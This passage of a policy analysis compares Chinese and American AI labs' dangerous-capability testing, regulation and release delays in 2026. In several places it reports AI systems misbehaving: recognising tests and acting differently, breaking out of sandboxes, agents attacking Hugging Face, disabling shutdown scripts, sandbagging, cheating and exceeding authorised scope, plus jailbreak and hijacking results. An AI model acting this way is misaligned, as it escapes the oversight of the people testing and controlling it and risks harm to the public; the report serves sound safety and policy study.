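The last column, which is the most relevant here, covers whether a developer tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, explains how it did so, and lets outsiders test the model. All five American companies scored higher on this than any of the three Chinese ones, though xAI's lead was narrow. The overall grades divide less clearly by country, with Zhipu and Alibaba ahead of xAI.

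A C- for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and incident handling, helped Zhipu's and Alibaba's overall grades. Meta received a D- in this category and xAI an F. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that in December the reviewers also praised practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba therefore look respectable on everyday safety but poor on severe risks, as DeepSeek did in its publications.

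The changes in grades between editions are less reliable than the ranking. The institute kept 35 indicators from December but added two, on major incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. Either the new indicators or the new panelist might explain Zhipu's fall from D to D-. DeepSeek and xAI fell further, from D to F. The July evidence also predates Zhipu's two most capable models of the summer.

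To try to avoid marking Chinese companies down for following a different system, the American institute gave its panel a guide to Chinese regulation. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A more serious weakness than possible bias is that the institute often can't tell, as with DeepSeek, whether a company ran tests privately or didn't run them. The index therefore can't confirm that the missing results in SemiAnalysis's study reflect missing tests.

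### GPT-5.5, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max

The institute also published the evidence it gave the panel, including each developer's disclosures about tests for dangerous capabilities in one flagship model. The table compares OpenAI's disclosures with Zhipu's and Alibaba's.

| Risk | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | GLM-5 (Zhipu) | Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Rated High but below Critical; seven kinds of in-house test, plus outside tests by SecureBio and CAISI | No details of any evaluation | Nothing |
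| Cyberattacks | Rated High but below Critical; four kinds of in-house test, plus outside tests by Irregular, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | One benchmark score, presented as a measure of ability | Nothing |

When a developer publishes the details of a test, outsiders can check its conclusions. In one biology test, OpenAI asked its model three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written out. It also gave the test to 12 people with PhDs, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Readers can compare the model's score with that figure and judge whether the comparison supports OpenAI's rating. A biologist can argue that the questions were too easy, or that OpenAI should have compared the model with novices.

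Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. The institute's researchers noted that Zhipu had not presented this as part of a risk assessment. Zhipu offered the score as evidence that GLM-5 was good at a task, and did not say what score would have been too high. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk of its Claude Opus 4.7.

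Alibaba does disclose some safety information, despite its blank entries. The reviewers credited it with "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning its model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions, and judged it more open about this than its peers. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which its AI acted without permission. Both findings concern loss of control and don't help anyone judge whether Qwen could assist with a weapon.

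The American record also has gaps. The reviewers found that almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI admitted that its staff had used a model widely before outsiders finished testing it. But the public can at least read about these tests, while the biology and cyber entries for DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen list none.

### Outside tests of Zhipu's next two models

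Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. About three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own for cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security (whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent built on the model).

CAISI tested cyber capabilities on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how powerful an attack it can build from them. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

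The safeguards results were mixed:

- **Openly malicious cyber requests:** GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Building attacks as an agent:** GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the instructions did not announce a malicious purpose.
- **Sensitive biology questions:** it answered more of these than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.
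- **Hijacking:** none of 31 public attacks succeeded in making it carry out an attacker's task. Attacks that CAISI developed specifically for each model worked better, though GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters, but tested the American models with the filters their public versions have. This comparison is slightly unfair to Zhipu, whose own service may also have filters, but it reflects the danger accurately because downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 run without them. CAISI also warned that users can remove an open-weight model's refusals entirely, so the results measure only how easy misuse is through prompting.

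Zhipu disclosed much more when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had the highest score on CyberGym. Zhipu said that it had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software, which it listed in a public ledger. The model did better than GLM-5.2 on two tests of exploiting such flaws, but was well behind Mythos. Zhipu's own service would have a filter and a monitor to catch harmful cyber requests, while the downloadable version would rely on training the model to resist abuse.

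Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Zhipu did not say whether it would test deliberately modified copies, a serious omission for an open-weight model, although it had claimed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey to do something similar. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable cyber models.

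Outside tests suggest that the two weeks were not enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models. But the result is plausible, because CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would build attacks without any jailbreak. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their systems.

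Irregular, a security company with less of a stake in the results, also tested GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks and violated instructions in separate tests. Irregular had previously tested GPT-5.5, and OpenAI included the findings in its safety report on that model. Pogorelec's article appeared on 30 October, eleven weeks after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

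Zhipu published more with GLM-5.3 than with its earlier models, and for the first time connected its cyber scores to a release decision. This is a partial example of the fourth step, because the scores measure the model's capabilities and outsiders had to find out for themselves how well the safeguards worked. SemiAnalysis's finding also implies that Zhipu had not covered all three kinds of severe risk by mid-September.

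### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot seems to have emphasized safety less than Zhipu in its releases. It released the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, 11 days after the model became available on its own service. That gap was almost as long as Zhipu's, but according to Inferential Gap, Zhipu was probably the first Chinese developer to stage a release explicitly for safety reasons. Moonshot also launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service first, and Willison quotes its promise to release the full weights by 4 November.

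Even a delay for commercial reasons gives outsiders some time to test a model before anyone can download it. That time is less useful if the developer announces a fixed release date before anyone knows the results. Inferential Gap criticizes Zhipu for this and prefers the policy of Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models. Thinking Machines says that the stages of its release process don't automatically end with releasing the weights, and that each stage should depend on what it has learned about the model and whether the world is ready.

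Outsiders have found problems with Kimi that would be relevant to such a decision. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for recognising that it was being tested. Several Chinese models also changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. Independent security researchers have since described a case in which Kimi K3 got out of a test environment. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions it alongside similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the problem is not unique to Chinese developers.

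Neo Research's finding and Fangcun's similar worry about DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash affect how much readers can trust published test results. A developer that wants credit for its results should therefore report how often the model appeared to notice it was being tested.

### Nationality, distance from the frontier or open weights?

A company's nationality predicts the gap in safety reporting fairly well but not perfectly. In the July index, all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral, which is French. xAI, an American company with far more money than Mistral, barely passed. The leading American labs are as much an exception as the Chinese ones. Few people comparing only Zhipu and xAI would conclude that safety reporting is typical of American companies.

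Open-weight release might explain some of the rest. GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 are all open-weight models, and their developers published no real dangerous-capability assessments. But Alibaba has usually not released the weights of its Max models, so open-weight release probably doesn't explain why it published nothing on Qwen 3.5 Max's biological or cyber risks. Open-weight release is also a poor justification for not publishing assessments, because the developer can't withdraw the model later.

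The explanation most favourable to Chinese developers is that their models are behind the frontier. A lab whose model is half a year behind may reasonably think that others have already tested for the dangers and that its release adds little risk. Zhipu gives this explanation some support, since the company published more about cyber risk as its models approached the American ones.

But distance from the frontier can't be the whole explanation. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, and Anthropic rated its own Opus 4.7 about level with Opus 4.6. That makes GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 roughly comparable, although CAISI and Anthropic used different tests. Anthropic published results from three kinds of cyber test for Opus 4.7, and from a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute simulated an attack on a corporate network. Zhipu published no cyber results for GLM-5.2.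 Distance is an even weaker explanation for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is about level with the best American models on the company's own benchmarks.

Different legal requirements probably explain part of the remaining difference. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so some of American labs' disclosures in 2026 were mandatory. The Asia Society found that frontier labs in China generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Several interviewees added that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety. A company that treats safety as compliance will publish dangerous-capability tests when a regulator asks for them, but according to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly don't require such tests to be published.

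## Government rules in place of company pledges

People often respond to figures like SemiAnalysis's by arguing that Chinese companies publish few voluntary safety policies because the state regulates them. On this view, American labs write their own rules partly because the US government has written few, a reason that doesn't apply to Chinese labs.

Government rules partly take the place of company pledges in China. In 2023 state rules delayed Chinese chatbots for months, far longer than Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights. But the government was mainly worried about content. No binding Chinese rule yet requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, or to stop when a model reaches a set level of capability.

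### What a developer must do before launch

The strongest rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures cover banned political content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property.

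Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, described China's approval process for AI models in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*. Before releasing a model, a company runs a set of tests and submits them to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with accounts and API access so that officials can try the model. Historically, companies haven't had to hand over the model's parameters. Approval was essentially a licence in 2023 and has since become more like registration. Companies spend most of their compliance time on political and social content, and the required tests don't cover cyberattacks.

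Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can fine it under other laws. Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* reported in 2025 that a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law would raise the maximum fine for companies to 10 million yuan, a little over €1 million. The legislature adopted the amendment that October. For a company the size of Alibaba, losing permission to run a chatbot would be a much bigger threat than the fine.

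The tests themselves come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The T marks it as recommended, so it has no legal force of its own, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial misconduct
- infringement of other people's rights
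- unreliable answers in specialised services, such as medical ones

The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

These are minimum standards for a model's answers, like the "baselines" in the alliance's pledge. A request for help with a terrorist attack would probably fall under the first group, so the standard has some relevance to severe harm. But a model with expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens could easily pass by refusing the right questions.

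The 2023 measures also exempt developers that don't offer their technology to the Chinese public. The duty to file so depends on running a service, and it is unclear whether a company that only releases model weights for download would have to file. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so regulators still have authority over them, but the rules are poorly suited to open-weight models.

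### Severe risks in the national framework

Chinese officials discuss severe risks at greatest length in non-binding guidance. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is unrelated to the Shanghai AI Lab's framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already listed catastrophic risks, including non-experts using AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. TC260 recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training data. It also proposed registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This resembles a capability threshold, but TC260 gave no figure, and no binding rule has since made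 registration mandatory.

Version 2.0 went further on both dangers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to its warning that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about weapons, and its proposal for "circuit breakers" that would let people shut down a system in an extreme situation. TC260 also discussed how criminals could turn open-weight models into malicious ones, but its remedy was weak, asking only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

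The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers behaviour that American labs had reported in their own systems. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming any company, but the last one closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 also notes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of progress. Western labs' disclosures have evidently influenced what Chinese officials worry about, but haven't led to matching duties.

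In Version 3.0, TC260 is also more candid about open-weight models, acknowledging that users can remove or weaken the models' safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders struggle to check safety rules that the developer alone designed.

The framework grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, describes five levels of risk, with detailed rules for each industry to follow. Considering how widely a system is used makes sense for a medical chatbot, which is riskier in a thousand hospitals than in one. It works less well for a model that can write new cyberattacks, because such a model may be dangerous before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals it.

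TC260 presents the framework as a basis for consensus, and China's foreign ministry described version 3.0 as setting out recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). On catastrophic risks, one of the framework's stated principles is to "actively study" guidelines that people could agree on, which implies that TC260 doesn't think such guidelines exist yet.

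The framework still matters because it may lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, which covered labelling AI-generated content, were in effect within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. But labelling concerns what users see, which the regulator already had the power and motive to act on. It is less clear that guidance on biological weapons or loss of control would become law as quickly.

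Companies also help write these documents. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms that companies took part in drafting the latest version. Employees who work on the framework have at least had to think about severe risks, but taking part doesn't commit their company to anything.

### New rules for AI agents

Chinese officials have moved fastest on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say.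 Reuters does not mention a capability threshold for stricter duties, a requirement to publish test results or any specific penalty.

A mandatory standard could give these demands more force. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that China's standards administration had approved a project to draft basic safety requirements for agents, and called it the world's first mandatory national standard for them. China Mobile and two state technical bodies are leading the drafting. The standard will cover agents that serve the public, and is supposed to turn broad red lines into requirements that testers can check. Regulators could then use it to decide which products may enter the market.

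If the final text keeps that purpose, it will come closer than anything else in Chinese law to blocking a product because of what it might do on its own. An agent that exceeded its permissions or misused its tools could fail the test and be kept off the market. But the standard is still in development, and it covers finished products, so it presumably wouldn't apply to a developer that trained and published an extremely capable model but never sold an agent built on it.

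ET Net, a Hong Kong financial news service, reported in June 2026 that the market regulator also planned to make a standard on identity codes for agents compulsory at a suitable time. ByteDance's Volcano Engine helped write the series of standards it belongs to. An identity code would help investigators trace an agent that had caused harm, but it wouldn't show in advance whether the agent was dangerous.

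The industry ministry's new benchmark is further from Western practice. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to help build it. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and use automated attacks to look for weaknesses. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, so the centre has probably adopted that standard's list. If so, the benchmark will test more thoroughly for risks that developers already have to address, and add little on biological weapons or loss of control.

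| Document | Legal force | Capability threshold | Publication of results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | None | Not required | Correction orders, suspension, fines under other laws |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used for filings | None, only minimum scores for answers | Not required | None of its own |
| Governance Framework 1.0 (2024) | Guidance | Proposed for registration, with no figure | Suggests disclosing abilities and risks | None |
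| Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 (2025, 2026) | Guidance | None that triggers a binding duty | Not required | None |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | Government policy | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Agent safety standard (planned) | Mandatory once adopted | Undecided | Undecided | Could keep a product off the market |
| Industry ministry benchmark (planned) | Testing tool | None announced | None announced | None announced |

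According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis also found in its study of model releases that version 3.0 of the national framework creates no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

### Do the rules constrain more than pledges would?

Government rules probably constrain Chinese AI developers more than company pledges do on the risks the rules cover. Sheehan recalled that in 2023 companies held up releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the generative AI measures and processed the first approvals. Reuters also describes delays of months, and reports that companies launched several major products once the rules took effect. No Chinese company is known to have waited that long because of its own safety policy.

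Regulators have also removed products already on the market. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month campaign that began in April, mainly against disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality content. Officials also examined whether large models had the required registration and safety reviews. By early July they had removed more than 14,000 illegal products, including websites, apps and agents, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). That same month, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to shut down the customisable agents on their chatbots before new rules on human-like AI took effect, as DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports. Voluntary frameworks rarely lead companies to withdraw features like this.

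Zhipu's approach also lends the reply some support. The company has published no framework, but its stated policy is to notify a regulator about an unacceptably risky model. A company might do this if it thinks it should report bad news about a model to the state rather than the public.

But strict rules on content haven't made Chinese models hard to misuse. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* responds to a *Nature* article that praised China as a world leader in AI governance. It reports that researchers at the China Media Project, which follows Chinese media, easily got DeepSeek's R1 to explain in English how to produce anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max did the same when they tried a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier and OpenAI had since blocked. Media researchers can't easily tell whether a recipe would work, so this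 is weaker evidence than a test by biologists. But it does show that a model can satisfy Chinese regulators and still have poor safeguards against severe misuse.

A stronger case for the reply rests on informal control. According to a companion essay from ChinaTalk, developers regularly talk to regulators. One of its contributors thinks a company with an unusually dangerous model would probably seek informal approval before release, for fear of a crackdown afterwards. Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. The state could therefore hold back a model without a published threshold, perhaps more effectively than a company's ethics committee could.

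There is little sign that it had done so by the summer of 2026. The same contributor observed that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to come out without close scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Secret scrutiny would be hard to detect, but American labs could not rely on it any more than on DeepSeek's private tests.

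The existing system may make it easy for China to add tests for severe risks. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the checks that companies already complete before release. He saw an early sign of this in July 2026, when regulators made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. If the CAC did the same for biological weapons, Chinese developers would be required to do testing that most American labs committed to only voluntarily, at least until California's law. However, a safeguard against malicious code limits what a model will do for a user. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about a model whose abilities were themselves dangerous.

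Even then, regulation would be a poor explanation for the missing frameworks. A Chinese company can obey the CAC and also publish its own policy, as DeepSeek briefly did. The filing rules don't prevent a company from describing its tests for biological risk, and they don't produce results that could replace that description. Regulation may explain why companies see no need for public promises about content, which the state already limits in detail, but it doesn't explain their silence about dangers that the binding rules barely cover.

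### European law as a second route

Chinese developers may face stricter duties on severe risks under European Union law than under Chinese law. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, putting a model in a public repository for download can count as placing it on the market, so the Act can cover open-weight developers too.

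The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not from the duties for systemic-risk models.

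A standard approximation for the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters active at any one time and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Computing power is only a rough proxy for ability, and an efficient developer can build a strong model without crossing the line. But it is a binding duty that grows stricter with the scale of the model itself, which Chinese law doesn't have.

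Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It might have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no office or revenue in Europe, and a company can also leave the market. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea, so European law may reduce access to a model without making it safer.

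Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU code of practice, which asks for a safety framework. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. Companies can join later, so the list may have changed by the end of 2026. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

DeepSeek's V4 model card and December policy echo the code, which is the best evidence that the European approach works even when a developer hasn't signed. The timing also fits, since the Commission's enforcement powers began eleven days before DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813, the model whose systemic risks DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess.

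A European motive would also help explain why DeepSeek's policy disappeared after a day. The code asks signatories to give their full framework to the Commission's AI Office, but to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company writing mainly for European regulators could take its summary off the web and still have a complete policy to show them.

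## Holding back: the calls to slow down and the Chinese response

Holding back a model is the step of adoption that requires the largest sacrifice, because the company gives up revenue or part of its lead. The leading US labs did it several times in 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Chinese state media attacked the call as a plan to contain China. There is no public record of a Chinese developer slowing down in response. The clearest case of a Chinese lab holding back a model is still Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

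### What US labs held back

| What the lab held back | For how long | What it did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos (Anthropic) | February to June 2026 | Gave access to selected defenders |
| Parts of Astra's development and release (OpenAI) | Several weeks in the summer | Strengthened safeguards, then released Astra in September with limits on its cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Shelved before its planned October release | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
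| Training of the next Claude model (Anthropic) | At least six weeks, from November to January | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model is a stronger step than delaying it, although OpenAI was selling a newer model within about two months.

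Anthropic probably lost more by holding back Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company, quotes Amodei's estimate from October that doing so had likely lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no safety incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had barred each new model that advances the frontier from research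 on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The independent evaluators who have begun working inside the company could in principle confirm the dates.

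Google, another US developer, kept building while Anthropic waited. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call in September, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### Amodei's call and the reply from Beijing

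Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He didn't want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and proposed three steps:

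1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supported measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

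Chinese state media responded within two days. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). China Daily also attacked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for backing Amodei. It described their agreement as a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

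The charge is partly fair. Amodei asked for tighter controls on China in the same essay, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. China would have joined the plan at the last step, after its competitors had agreed on the standards, though Amodei said the steps didn't have to come strictly in order. But a wish to stay ahead doesn't rule out a concern for safety.

In September, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua made a more testable claim, telling the Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" and that they "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Anthropic's delayed pretraining and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra count against this claim, while Google's conduct fits it fairly well.

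Most of the Chinese criticism concerned motives, not the danger. On the day of China Daily's editorial, the national standards committee released its new framework, which names the self-improving tendency that had alarmed Amodei. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced US models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In the same report, Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Even the critics were open to talks. The Straits Times' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026) reports that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions with the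 United States.

Chinese AI developers have said little in public about the call. The Global Times mainly quoted commentators on trade and telecoms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models, according to *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. The nearest thing to a developer's view came from Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, before Amodei's essay was published. He argued that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that a select few should not control it, according to *Chinese newspaper People’s Daily warns against ‘Iron Curtain’ in world AI* in The Straits Times.

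### What Chinese labs held back

Zhipu's delay is therefore a little surprising. It began in August, about a month before Amodei's call, so the call can't have prompted it. Zhipu could have been following Anthropic, which had already restricted Mythos for similar reasons. But Zhipu has not credited Anthropic, and a developer whose model could suddenly find thousands of software flaws might have delayed it anyway.

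Moonshot's conduct is closer to what a sceptic would expect. Researchers said that in August its Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. CNA reports that Moonshot did not respond to questions about this. There is no sign that Moonshot delayed anything as a result, and it later promised to release the next version's weights by a fixed date. OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents escaped. OpenAI's incident was more serious because its agents broke into another company's systems, while Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test. Still, a lab that had adopted the norm would at least be expected to explain what it had changed.

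The policy DeepSeek posted in December would require it to withhold some models, but no such case has come up. The only long delays in China were in 2023, when companies waited months for the state's rules on chatbots.

In July, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on overseas access to China's best models, while Washington was pressing American labs to restrict foreign access to theirs. Beijing may still impose those limits. If it did, it would be copying the US government's approach to national security, and Chinese labs could comply fully without testing any models for biological risk.

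### Pledges that wait for the other side

Meanwhile, the norm itself had changed. Anthropic's original 2023 policy made a pause depend on what the model could do and whether safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR's original proposal had included a similar exception, but only for an emergency that a developer would have to declare openly.

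A Chinese lab that faithfully copied the 2026 version would rarely have to stop, because it has no lead. So the fact that Chinese labs have not paused is weaker evidence that the norm hasn't spread than it would have been in 2023.

Conditional pledges can also leave both sides waiting. Suppose two labs can each pause or race, and both would most like to pause together. Each lab values that outcome at 10, racing while the other pauses at 8, both racing at 4, and pausing alone at 0. If a lab thinks the other will pause with probability p, it can expect

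- 10p from pausing, and
- 8p + 4(1 − p) from racing.

Pausing is better for a lab only if p, the probability that the other lab will pause, is above two thirds. If both labs are confident that the other will pause, both pause. If both doubt it, both race, and each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to doubt, even though neither has broken a promise.

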